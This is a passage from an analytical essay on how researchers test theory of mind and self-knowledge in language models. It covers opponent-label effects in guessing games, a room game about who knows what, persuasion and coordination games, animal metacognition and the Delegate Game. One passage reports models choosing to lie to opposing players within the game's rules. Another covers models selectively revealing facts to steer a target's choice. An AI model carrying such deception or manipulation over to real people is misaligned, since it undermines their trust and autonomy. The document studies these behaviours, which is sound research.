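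Some models' responses were more specific to the type of opponent. DeepSeek R1 averaged 2.3 steps against a human and 3.9 against a language model. Some of the written reasoning included the argument that language models learn from human text and so probably go about one step further than people do. This is at least a prediction about a kind of player, and it doesn't follow from a blanket assumption that machines are rational.

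### Recall, stereotype and hint

Accounts of the famous two-thirds game often give both the equilibrium and the results of experiments on people, so a model could have learned to associate "humans" with a number around 20 and "rational players" with 0. It would then make Kim's typical guesses without working out what anyone was thinking.

It would also need to associate machines with rationality, but people already do that, and models learn from what people write. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player version for money. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share guessing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Practice may explain part of the change, because the game against the machines always came later. Without the one session in which the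 game against people had come first, the difference in averages shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer significant.

The students who expected the machines to reason their way to 0 were wrong. Both programs, early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, guessed 50. A student who guessed 0 still beat them, because the average was then 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won, so the students could not tell from their payoffs that their beliefs about the machines were false.

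The models' beliefs about machines don't look very accurate either. In Kim's data, the 28 models' guesses against "other AI models" average 8.6, so if they played each other, the winning number would be about 5.8. A guess of 5 would beat the 0 that many of them chose. Without the seven models that did not qualify as self-aware, the winning number would be about 3.3, which is still closer to 5 than to 0.

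The prompt may also have encouraged the models to use the label. The models were asked how they would approach the guess strategically, "Considering you're playing against" a given kind of opponent. A model that follows instructions will try to use that detail. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports that a competitor's label affected even human participants' bids, whether or not they believed the label. When the experimenters said the opponent was certainly human, 61.4% of participants still guessed that it was an AI.

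A model that expects machines to guess low is doing a simple kind of opponent modelling, wherever the expectation came from. But it isn't tracking beliefs, because the label contains no information about what these particular opponents currently think. The phrase "like you" adds something only if the model consults an estimate of its own play. Kim's prompt could test this if it were given to models from companies other than OpenAI, with "AI models like you" changed to "AI models like GPT-4". If their guesses fell just as far, the reference to themselves would not explain the drop.

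### Identical copies tie at any number

A model playing against identical copies of itself does no better by guessing 0 than by guessing any other number, as long as they all make the same guess. Suppose *n* copies all guess *x*. The average is *x*, the target is 2*x*/3, and every copy misses it by *x*/3. They tie, and each gets 1/*n* of the prize. Four copies, for example, get a quarter each whether they all guess 0, 20 or 100.

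Language models usually choose with some randomness, so copies may give different answers. This doesn't make 0 a better guess either. If all four copies draw their guesses at random in the same way, each has the same chance of winning, so each still expects a quarter of the prize.

Players usually reach 0 by undercutting. If three opponents guess 30 and one player guesses 20, the average is 27.5 and the target is 18.3, so the player who guessed 20 wins. But if the opponents are copies of the player, they will undercut too, and everyone will tie at 20. A player reaches 0 by treating the others as independent and highly rational, which they could be without resembling the player. Barak and Costa-Gomes discuss students who guessed 0 because they expected the machines to cooperate, and similarly point out that any shared number splits the prize equally.

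Guessing 0 is still reasonable for a model that doubts that its opponents are copies or that they will reason as it does, but it isn't evidence that the model has thought about copies.

A better test would use a game, such as the public goods game, in which "my opponent is rational" and "my opponent will do what I do" lead to different choices. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave language models a two-player version. Each player receives 10 points a round and decides how many to put into a common pot, which grows by a factor of 1.6 and which the players then split equally. Each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the contributor, so a selfish player with an independent opponent should contribute nothing. But if two copies both contribute *c*, each ends the round with 10 − *c* + 1.6*c*, or 10 + 0.6*c*, so they do best by contributing all 10.

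Long and Teplica told four models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. The label changed contributions by up to about 4 points, but not consistently in the direction expected if the models were reasoning about copies. In the first study, three of the four models generally contributed less when playing "themselves" if told to put the common good first, and more if told to maximise their own points. With reworded prompts and no reminders of the opponent's identity, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed less when playing "themselves" in most conditions.

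In both of these studies the label was false, because the opponent was always a different model. A third study used four real copies. When told it was playing itself, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to put the common good first gave up to 2.5 points more, GPT-4o showed no reliable difference, and Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less. Long and Teplica say they are uncertain why the label has an effect. Some of the models' written reasoning mentions that both players are AIs with similar abilities, but it seldom discusses a model playing itself.

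### Controls for a label effect

Disguising the game makes recall harder. Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote it as a television contest in which players put stones into a pot. Most of the label effects remained. In the two-player version, Gemini 2.5 Flash put in 19.5 stones against students and 1.2 against a conference audience. The models were therefore not relying on the game's usual wording, though they might still have recognised the game from the range of 0 to 100 and the fraction of two-thirds.

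Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli changed the numbers too. Players chose a number from 1,250 to 8,761, and the target was nine-tenths of the average. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 5,005.5, should pick about 4,505. The next two steps of reasoning give 4,054 and 3,649, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. Six of the eight models most often stopped after three or four steps, so they could reason through an unfamiliar version. But the researchers compared opponent labels only in the ordinary game.

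Kader and Lee included a version with a target of four-thirds of the average, in which further steps of reasoning raise the guess and the equilibrium is 100. None of these studies tried Kim's labels in this version, though it would suit them well. A model that had learned to guess lower against machines would wrongly do so here, while one that worked out what rational opponents would do should guess higher.

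A label effect should also match how the opponents really play. For human opponents, *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses guesses recorded on MobLab, a platform for economic games, so researchers can check whether a model's guess would have won against people. However, it doesn't compare how a model plays under different opponent labels.

Researchers can study how models play against AI opponents by having them play each other. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi did this with four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). In each of five rounds, the models chose numbers from 0 to 200, aiming for half the average. Before each choice, every model predicted the average and what each player would do. The researchers concluded that the larger models tracked the average more accurately.

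Their figures don't clearly support this. From round 2 onwards, the largest model's predictions of the average were off by a mean of 22.6, and the second smallest model's by 16.4. Predicting the previous round's average each time would have been off by a mean of 21.7. In the last two rounds, the smallest model predicted exactly the previous round's average. The paper warns that the smaller models' improved play in this mixed group may reflect imitation rather than an ability to model others.

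Games between real copies have a similar problem when players get feedback. The same researchers had four identical copies play together, and the two larger models lowered their guesses over the rounds while the two smaller ones hardly did. Kader and Lee ran ten rounds with eleven copies and told the players the average and the target after each round. The models learned to play at higher levels, and the reasoning models learned faster than the others. A player can learn to do this from the falling averages without knowing that its opponents are copies.

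Experimenters could also make the label conflict with the opponents' play. They could show a model ten rounds in which players labelled "AI models" average about 40, or in which players labelled "humans" average about 3. If the model predicts that this play will continue, it should guess about 27 in the first case and 2 in the second. If it still guesses lower against the AI models, it is relying on the label despite the evidence. Long and Teplica came closest to this by using false labels, but they did not choose the opponents' moves to contradict the label. In one condition of their second study, where neither player had instructions to be generous or selfish, the label affected Claude Sonnet 4 significantly only in the first three rounds. The opponent's behaviour may have come to matter more than the label.

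Researchers could test more directly whether a model assumes that machines are rational by naming its opponents and choosing ones of known and different ability. In Kim's study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's guesses against other AI models averaged 46.8, so a newer model that joins a large group of GPT-3.5 Turbo players should guess about 31, two-thirds of that average. The newer model should guess 0 in a group of o1 players, because o1 always guessed 0 against other AI models. A model that treats all machines as rational would guess low in both groups.

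The model's training data might include GPT-3.5 Turbo's results, so the hardest version would use copies of the model. Some copies would play in thinking mode and others in non-thinking mode. The experimenters would record the copies' guesses without publishing them, then tell the model which group it was joining. To choose well in both groups, it would have to predict how its play changes when it can't reason first. That ability is closer to self-knowledge than anything a guess of 0 can show. None of the studies described here has done this.

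## Games in which the player must act on what others know

A player who knows only that its opponents are "humans" or "AI models" has no information about what they have seen, whereas Hare's chimpanzees had to act on what a particular rival had watched. A 2026 team game for language models is closer to those experiments than anything described so far. Players watch objects go into containers, and some of them leave the room and miss a change. The model has to decide whether it is worth paying to tell or ask someone what is inside.

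### One turn of the game

The model is player A. It plays with B on the Blue team, against C and D on the Red team. Each turn begins with a short story about a room with several containers, each of which holds at most one object. Nobody can see into a container, but everyone in the room knows what goes in and out. A player outside the room knows only who enters and leaves. At the end of the story, the game master announces a question about one container and names the player who will have to answer it. A correct answer earns that player's team a point, and the first team to reach four points wins. Before the answer, the model takes one action:

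- *Ask* any player what is in a container, which costs half a point.
- *Tell* any player what is in a container, which also costs half a point. The other players don't hear, and lying is allowed.
- *Pass*, which is free.

In one story, all four players are in a room with an empty bag, box and basket. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. The game master is going to ask B what is in the bag.

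B saw the apple go into the bag and doesn't know about the ball. If the model passes, B will say "apple" and Blue will get nothing. If the model tells B about the ball, Blue loses half a point for telling and gains one for B's correct answer, a net gain of half a point. Asking a question would use up half a point, and B would still answer incorrectly. The model should therefore tell B. If D had left the bag alone, B would have answered correctly without help, and telling B would have wasted half a point.

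Let *p* be the chance that B will answer correctly without help. Passing earns *p* on average, and telling earns 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The model should therefore tell B only if *p* is below one half. In this story, *p* is close to zero.

### Four conditions and their results

The game's designers wrote stories for 26 combinations of what the players know, and grouped them into four main conditions:

- *Own knowledge.* The model has to answer the question itself. It should pass if it has been in the room throughout, and ask B if it left while others stayed behind.
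- *Teammate's knowledge.* B has to answer. The model should pass if B has been in the room throughout, and tell B if B left and missed a change.
- *True or false belief.* B has to answer and is always outside. The model should tell B only if the contents have changed since B left.
- *Teammate or opponent.* The model should pay to help its own team answer, but not to help the other team.

They tested 28 models released since 2024 and ten people. They report that non-thinking models older than GPT-5 (2025) failed in every condition, while later ones did as well as people at judging what others knew. No non-thinking model was clearly above chance at judging its own knowledge. Thinking models did much better, and the best were nearly perfect, even at judging their own knowledge.

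The date isn't a sharp dividing line. The older GPT-4o was one of seven more capable non-thinking models that the designers checked further, and it chose correctly 90% of the time in the teammate's knowledge condition. The table shows the averages for this group. For the last column, the models answered a question in words instead of choosing an action. That column covers only six models because one didn't keep to one-word answers.

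| Condition | Ordinary story | Players' knowledge listed | Question in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| True or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | not tested |

Five of the seven models scored exactly 50% on tests of their own knowledge. A player that always passes would get that score, because passing is right if the player stayed in the room and wrong if it left. These models were probably acting as if they always knew the answer, rather than guessing.

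### What the controls exclude

A model could fail because it misunderstands the rules or can't work out when half a point is worth spending. To test this, the designers replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and left the rules and payoffs unchanged. Scores rose in all four conditions, and six of the seven models scored perfectly on their own knowledge. These models could therefore choose well once they had the right information about the players. Xie and colleagues found something similar in hide-and-seek, where GPT-5.4 used an opponent's belief well but was bad at inferring it.

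Having the list isn't enough for every model to get the answer. When the designers gave it to the seven weakest models still available, the models' average score on their own knowledge rose only from 39.3% to 48.9%, well within the margin of error.

The questions in words checked whether the models had followed the story. The models passed the classic false-belief test, naming the object B had in mind 99.7% of the time when B had a false belief. But they played badly in the condition built on such beliefs. *SimpleToM* (2024) had already reported that models could state what someone knew and then fail to apply it.

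The two figures come from slightly different sets of stories. The question about B's belief covered only stories in which that belief was false, while play also included stories in which B already knew the truth. The models' typical mistake in play was to tell B something B already knew. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, paid to tell B that there was an orange in the bag, although B had watched C put it there. A model that always assumes an absent teammate needs help could therefore get 99.7% on the question and 50% in play.

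In a third control, some stories had extra events that didn't affect what anyone knew about the container in question, and others had extra changes in what the players knew or believed. Among the non-thinking models that could judge a teammate's knowledge at all, only the extra changes in knowledge or belief lowered scores. This counts against the explanation that the models simply get lost in long stories.

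### Whether the gap is about the self

In the scenarios that test the models' own knowledge, the payoffs make it less clear that asking is the right action, so poor results there don't clearly show that the models can model others but not themselves. Suppose C puts an apple in the box, the model leaves, and the game master is going to ask the model what is in the box. Passing earns one point if the apple is still there and nothing if it has been moved, while asking B earns half a point either way. The model should therefore ask only if it thinks the apple has probably been moved, and nothing in the story settles how likely that is. In one reasoning trace, the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 worked out that asking would earn half a point and passing a full point if the object hadn't moved. It passed, which the designers counted as an error.

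The teammate conditions don't have this problem, because the model's input includes the change that B missed, which is enough to establish that B will be wrong. Part of the gap may therefore come from the penalty for asking. If that penalty were only a tenth of a point, the model should ask whenever *p* is below 0.9, and passing would be much harder to defend.

The price can't explain the verbal answers. The question was whether the model knew "for certain" what the container held. After the model leaves the room, the right answer is no, however likely it is that the apple is still there. Claude Opus 4.6 got 52.5% on this question and 98.3% on the same question about B.

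Even so, the two questions also differ in what the story includes. It includes any event that B missed but can't include one that the model missed, so the model has to consider that something may have happened without being mentioned. Readers of stories usually assume the opposite. The list of players' knowledge removed this difficulty by adding that things can happen while the model is out of the room, so the rise to 91.9% may be due largely to that reminder.

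A fairer comparison would have B and the model leave the room together while C stayed inside. The experimenters would then ask the model whether it and B each knew for certain what was in the box. A model that answers yes for itself and no for B has trouble reasoning about its own perspective, while one that answers yes for both fails to account for events it wasn't told about.

The designers point out that children, too, recognise this kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five. They add that scores in the own-knowledge condition didn't correlate with scores in any other condition, which might suggest a separate ability. But when most models always pass and score about 50%, there is too little variation for a correlation to appear.

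### What a sceptic could still say

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses two criteria for a valid test, taken from the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti. The task must require the subject to distinguish another's mental state from its own knowledge, and the experimenters must rule out simpler processes such as associative learning or keyword matching. The game clearly meets the first criterion, because the model has information that the bag contains a ball but has to act on B's belief that it contains an apple.

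The second is harder to meet. A player could follow the rule "if a teammate has to answer and was out of the room when the contents last changed, tell them". That player would act correctly in every story about a teammate without representing any beliefs. Povinelli and Vonk proposed almost the same rule for the chimpanzees. The control with extra changes in knowledge doesn't exclude it either, because a player following the rule also has to keep track of who was in the room at each change.

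The designers searched four open collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from the game. Most were rare or absent, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the game. But in every classic false-belief test, too, someone leaves a room and misses what happens. A player in this game can miss a change only by being outside the room. Adding unfamiliar ways to miss a change, such as the badges in the proposed goggles test, would show whether a model has a general notion of not knowing or only a rule about leaving rooms.

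Thinking models usually retell the story and write down what each player knows before they choose. In effect, they write the list that the designers gave the non-thinking models. The designers accept that this text might trigger a memorised response, such as telling a teammate who doesn't know. That could explain the final choice, but the model still has to get the list right for a story it hasn't seen before. It might do so by understanding what the players know or by applying the rule about rooms, so the sceptic's question is now about the list instead of the action.

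Extra changes in knowledge also made thinking models worse at judging what others knew, but not at judging what they themselves knew. The designers take this as tentative evidence that the models judge their own knowledge correctly without tracking mental states. But a player that fully understood its own ignorance might also be unaffected by the extra changes. To know whether it should ask, it mostly needs to notice that it left and that someone else stayed, and what the others believe makes no difference.

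The designers also scored lying. When an opponent is about to answer correctly, the model can give up half a point to mislead them and save Red's point. The seven non-thinking models scored only 14.8% on this measure, and 28.6% with the list, while thinking models lied more readily. A low score is poor evidence that a model fails to understand its opponent, because the lie is worthwhile only if the opponent is more likely than not to believe it, and an opponent has good reason to distrust a rival who gives up points to be helpful. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study lied less than their predecessors, possibly because their makers had trained them to be more honest.

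### Ten people and a larger comparison

The ten people did well in every condition, which shows that the instructions are clear enough to follow and that the task is possible, but not how people in general would do. If ten out of ten people succeed at a task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of people like them still goes down to about 69%. "Human-level" here means about as good as these ten, who were motivated enthusiasts from channels for people interested in AI alignment. They are probably more used to logic puzzles than most people and may know the false-belief test.

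*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) had a larger comparison group, of 40 people recruited online. Its task reverses the usual test, because the player has to produce a belief by moving people and objects. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a player can bring both of them there, take Liam out, and then move Ava. There were 600 tasks, some with several such goals at once. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only one of six models to outperform the human group, although the researchers had first excluded anyone who failed two easy tasks.

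Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly 84% of the time but produced the right beliefs only 34% of the time. GPT-5 showed no such gap, with 77% on the questions and 80% on the actions. But GPT-5 still produced the right beliefs on 74 of the 102 tasks where it got at least one question wrong. If it used the same understanding of the characters' beliefs for both, we would expect it to succeed or fail at both together more often, as in Sober's two-task test.

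Slater and colleagues say that shortcuts could explain the results, and note that the models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. But GPT-5's success rates on false beliefs had a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points across five settings, which chance alone could produce with 88 tasks per setting. The characters also go wherever the player sends them, so the player has to work out what they will see but not what they will decide.

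### Persuading someone whose wishes are hidden

To change a person's decision, it helps to know both what they want and what they know. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a persuasion game around this idea in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts and can't lie, while the target starts with five of them.

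Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target dislikes fast AI development, likes public trust in AI, and initially prefers C. If it learns that A slows development and C speeds it up, it switches to A. But if it also learns that B slows development and increases public trust, it chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal those first two facts and withhold the others. A persuader who reveals six facts at random succeeds about 7.5% of the time.

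The target was a program that always chose the best proposal given the information it had. It answered truthfully when the persuader asked about its knowledge or preferences, but never volunteered anything. The persuader could see these on the screen in the *revealed* condition but had to ask about them in the *hidden* condition.

In the hidden condition, 124 people succeeded in 29% of about 200 games. Their success rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of OpenAI's o1-preview, which wasn't reliably above the 10% that Moore and colleagues allowed for chance. In the revealed condition, o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people only 22%. The model could work out which facts would change the target's mind only when it didn't have to find out the target's mental state for itself.

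o1-preview's mistake was to reveal facts too soon. In its first message, it revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions. This resembles the failure in the ask, tell or pass game, where non-thinking models didn't pay to find out what was in the box. In both games, the player has to notice that it lacks information and that somebody else could supply it.

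Moore and colleagues tried to help o1-preview in several ways, with 20 games for each. When it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on every turn, it succeeded in 80% of games. After seeing an example of a successful game, it succeeded in 60%. A hint that it might ask about preferences made it ask more often but didn't improve its results. So the model could play the hidden game quite well in the right format, and its failure in the ordinary version doesn't show that it lacked the ability.

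The human results are hard to interpret too. Some people succeeded every time and others never did, and seeing the target's preferences didn't help. Moore and colleagues suggest that people ask about others' wishes out of habit, even when the answer is on the screen. People may also have struggled with the instructions, since the game involves up to 17 pieces of information.

### Success without asking

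The newer model o3 did no better at finding out what the target wanted. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that o3 succeeded in 6% of hidden games and 65% of revealed ones against the same program. They then replaced the program with people acting on preferences the experimenters had given them. Against these people, o3 succeeded in 51% of hidden games while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Human persuaders succeeded in 34%, though the difference could be due to chance.

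To see why, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each of these conversations. In the hidden condition, o3 and the human persuaders would each have persuaded it only 2% of the time. The human targets almost never chose worse than the program would have. But they volunteered information, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could choose the one the persuader wanted, while the program always kept its first choice. These results come from fewer than half of the games, mainly because many targets had failed to pick the right proposal for their assigned preferences at the start.

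Success at persuading people is therefore weak evidence that the persuader, human or model, has worked out what they think. The program is a better test because it responds only to the right facts, but it may disadvantage a model that relies on the cues people normally give in conversation. Moore and colleagues say o3 may also have failed because of difficulties with planning and working memory.

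### When neither player knows the other

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a game in which the right choice depends entirely on who knows what. Two copies of a model each get a profession and have to pick the same word from a list without communicating. If one is a tailor and the other a surgeon, the list might be *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*.

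If the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions, they should pick *stitches*, which fits both. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, they should pick *scalpel*, because the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing. If neither knows the other's profession, the expected answer is *bicycle*, the one common word that has nothing to do with either profession. Both players know which of these situations they are in. The words are the same in all three situations, so a player that relies only on associations between words and professions can't get all three right.

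Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations, but did poorly in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Even with that prompt, most of the other models made the expected choice in the third situation only 10% to 30% of the time, and without it they nearly always failed. They tended to pick the word for their own profession, as if the other player knew what that profession was.

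Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage, because Rocca and colleagues used it to write the word lists, and it may have found its own associations easy to recognise. They also used only ten lists and haven't yet tested people. The lack of human results matters most when neither player knows the other, because *bicycle* is the right answer only if the other player also chooses it, and two people might not both do so.

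## Evidence that a model knows its own abilities

In the ask, tell or pass game, non-thinking models mostly acted as if they knew what was in the box, even when they didn't know because they had left the room in the story. A model can also lack an ability, such as solving a certain kind of chemistry problem, and the prompt won't contain that information. To judge whether to attempt the problem, the model needs some information about itself, or a good substitute.

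The student in the earlier example, who skips an exam question, may know only that it is hard, which a stranger could also tell. She may know that it is hard *for her*, even if her classmates find it easy. Or she may know what she would write if she had to answer, without knowing whether it is right. A person can have one of these grades of self-knowledge without another. For example, someone with a name on the tip of her tongue knows that she knows it but can't yet say it.

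Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, distinguishes public from private metacognition by whether someone else could make the same judgement. Judging whether you can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology is public metacognition, because a friend could predict your success about as well as you can. But to judge whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which no one else can do for you. Public metacognition is useful, but it doesn't require access to one's own mind.

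### A third paddle for a dolphin

The first published study of metacognition in an animal, by J. David Smith and colleagues in 1995, tested one bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin had to choose the left paddle after a tone of 2,100 Hz and the right paddle after any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. The closer a low tone came to 2,100 Hz, the more often the dolphin got it wrong. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one at 1,200 Hz. The dolphin rarely used it after the lowest tones and used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

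It looks as if the dolphin opted out when it felt unsure. Hampton lists three other ways to produce the same pattern:

- *Reward history.* Tones just below 2,100 Hz had often led to mistakes and no reward, so the dolphin may have learned to choose the third paddle after those particular tones.
- *Its own behaviour.* Animals hesitate when they don't know how to respond. The dolphin may have learned that hesitating usually ended badly and used that as its cue.
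- *Response competition.* After a difficult tone, the dolphin had only a weak tendency to choose left or right. With all three paddles available at once, it would choose the third more often simply because nothing else attracted it.

The reward for opting out makes the problem worse. In *The comparative study of metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues used formal models to examine such explanations and confirmed that directly rewarding an "uncertain" response supports associative learning. An animal can then learn when to choose that response just as it learns any other.

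Hampton proposes controlling for reward history by moving the task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the target and 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as the lower tones. A dolphin that opts out when it is unsure should immediately opt out near 3,100 Hz, whereas one that has learned which tones to avoid would have to learn again for the new range.

### Declining before the test appears

Hampton's own experiment with rhesus monkeys, published in 2001, dealt with the other two explanations by changing the order of events. A monkey studied an image and, after a delay, chose whether to take a test it had not yet seen. If it took the test and picked out the studied image, it received a favourite reward. If it declined, it always received a less attractive one. On some trials it had to take the test.

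The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they had chosen than on the ones they were forced to take. If they had declined at random, accuracy would have been the same on both. They decided before seeing the test, so they couldn't have been reacting to their own hesitation over it, and there was no answer to compete with the decision to decline. They also saw new images every day. When Hampton showed them no image to remember, they overwhelmingly declined. They also declined more often after long delays than after short ones.

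A monkey might still have recognised that it was inattentive, from its posture for example, and learned that it does badly on tests in that state. This would explain the trials with no image only if seeing an image is what makes the monkey attentive. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation.

Other researchers withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials, so that animals couldn't tell which response had earned which reward. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe this method and a test of response competition. In the test, apes and macaques look for food in opaque tubes, and they can bend down to check a tube before choosing. They might skip the check only because knowing where the food is makes them reach for it. If so, better food should make them reach sooner and check less, but it did not.

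Sceptics and supporters have moved closer together on whether associative learning can explain the results. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, argued that associative mechanisms explain some of the important results poorly, and Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning can't account for everything the primates do. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images one after another and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys avoided the test more often when the two images had appeared close together, which made the order harder to remember. Hampton was less tentative than before in a 2019 paper, writing that some monkey metacognition appears to depend on introspection of private mental states.

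Two doubts remain, and both apply to language models. Subias and colleagues cite the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being uncertain and knowing that one is uncertain. A monkey might decline because uncertainty makes it anxious, without representing itself as uncertain. They also point out that people use external cues to judge their own knowledge, so an animal that uses such cues may be judging its knowledge as people do.

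### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out test for language models. Asking a model how confident it is wouldn't settle much, because its training text contains countless examples of people expressing confidence and doubt. In the Delegate Game, the model has to act on its confidence instead:

1. The model answers several hundred questions in an ordinary test. This baseline shows which ones it gets right.
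2. At the start of the game, it sees a record of 50 other questions, with its own answers and whether a teammate got each one right.
3. It then sees new questions from the baseline test one at a time. For each, it either answers or hands the question to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

A model should delegate when its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's. If the teammate gets 40% of questions right, the model should keep a question it has a 60% chance of getting right and hand over one it has a 20% chance of getting right. The game gives no reward after each decision, so the model can't learn during play which questions to avoid, whereas the dolphin could learn which tones to avoid.

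The model may have learned that before play, though. People write a lot about which subjects are difficult, so a model could delegate questions that *sound* hard. Ackerman therefore recorded surface cues for every question: its subject, the type of answer, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, how difficult human experts had rated it. As a further control, Ackerman asked models that reveal the probabilities of their possible answers what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right.

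### How question length can imitate self-knowledge

This invented example shows why those controls matter. A model takes a baseline test of 100 short questions and 100 long ones, and gets 80 of the short ones and 40 of the long ones right. In the game, it answers 90% of the short questions and 10% of the long ones, choosing at random within each group, regardless of whether it can answer them correctly. The last two columns show another model with the same baseline results that answers the same number of questions of each length but more often picks ones it can answer correctly.

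| Baseline result (invented) | Length rule: kept | Length rule: delegated | Some self-knowledge: kept | Some self-knowledge: delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 72 | 8 | 76 | 4 |
| Short, wrong | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Long, right | 4 | 36 | 8 | 32 |
| Long, wrong | 6 | 54 | 2 | 58 |

The model with the length rule seems to know its own abilities quite well. It had been right on 76% of the questions it kept and 44% of those it delegated. The correlation between being right and keeping the question is 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

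A partial correlation removes the part of this relationship that length can explain. It predicts both the baseline result and the decision from the question's length, then correlates what is left over. If *r* is the ordinary correlation, *a* the correlation between length and being right, and *b* the correlation between length and keeping the question, then

partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

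For the length rule, *a* is 0.41 and *b* is 0.80 (counting short as the higher value). Their product is 0.33, the same as *r*, so the partial correlation is zero. The other model's ordinary correlation is 0.49 and its partial correlation is 0.30.

A better team score doesn't prove self-knowledge either, because knowing which questions are hard is often enough to delegate well. Suppose the teammate gets 60% of questions right whatever their length, and the model would also get 60% if it answered everything. If the model uses the length rule to decide which questions to delegate, the team gets 68%.

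The correction can only remove measured cues. If a model delegated questions because they contained rare surnames, and rare surnames were not among the controls, the result would still count as self-knowledge. The correction can also remove real self-knowledge. A model that can tell it is bad at organic chemistry loses credit for that, because the question's subject is one of the controls.

### Weak and uneven results

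Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on four sets of questions. These were graduate-level science questions and obscure factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Many models had partial correlations clearly above zero, and newer models generally did better. But the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, about the same as the better model's in the invented example. Few models showed the effect in all four sets.

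Accuracy is a crude measure of what a model might sense about itself, since a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. So Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With four options, entropy is 0 bits if one option has all the probability and 2 bits if each has 25%. The partial correlation between baseline entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Entropy was available only for multiple-choice questions and for some of the models.

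This is better evidence that something inside the model guides the decision. In Perner's terms, a model with high entropy is uncertain. The correlation means that this uncertainty, or something connected with it, also affects a different kind of choice, but it doesn't require the model to represent itself as uncertain.

Response competition is a possible explanation here too. When the model chooses what to write next, the letters for the four answers compete with the letter for "delegate". If no answer is strong, the model may choose "delegate" by default, as with the dolphin's third paddle. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first wrote only whether it would answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained in the models tested. The models still saw the question before deciding, so this control is weaker than Hampton's.

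A low score may also reflect a model's reluctance to delegate more than a lack of self-knowledge. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some were very reluctant to delegate at all, even to one with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering, and Ackerman thinks this may explain GPT-5's poor result in non-thinking mode. Reluctance limits how strongly delegation can correlate with wrong answers. If a model would get 50 of 100 questions right on its own and delegates only five, the correlation is only 0.23 even if it would have got all five wrong.

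Other results suggest real limits in the models' self-knowledge. When models kept a question instead of delegating it, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time, so the confidence they acted on may have differed from the confidence Ackerman measured. Models also misread surface cues. Several delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Claude Opus 4.1 gave its own earlier score as 22%, 36% and 64% in different explanations of its decisions.

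Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 got a team score higher than both its own score and its teammate's. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones. If a model and its teammate each got half the questions right, independently of each other, a model that knew exactly which ones it would get wrong could raise the team's score from 50% to 75%. Nobody has given people the same game, so we can't say how far below human performance these results are.

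How well the controls distinguish knowing that a question is hard in general from knowing that it is hard for this model depends on how complete the list of cues is. A more direct test would compare two models that are equally accurate but fail on different questions. If each model's delegations follow its own mistakes more closely than the other model's mistakes, a shared idea of what is difficult can't be the reason.

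### The Second Chance Game

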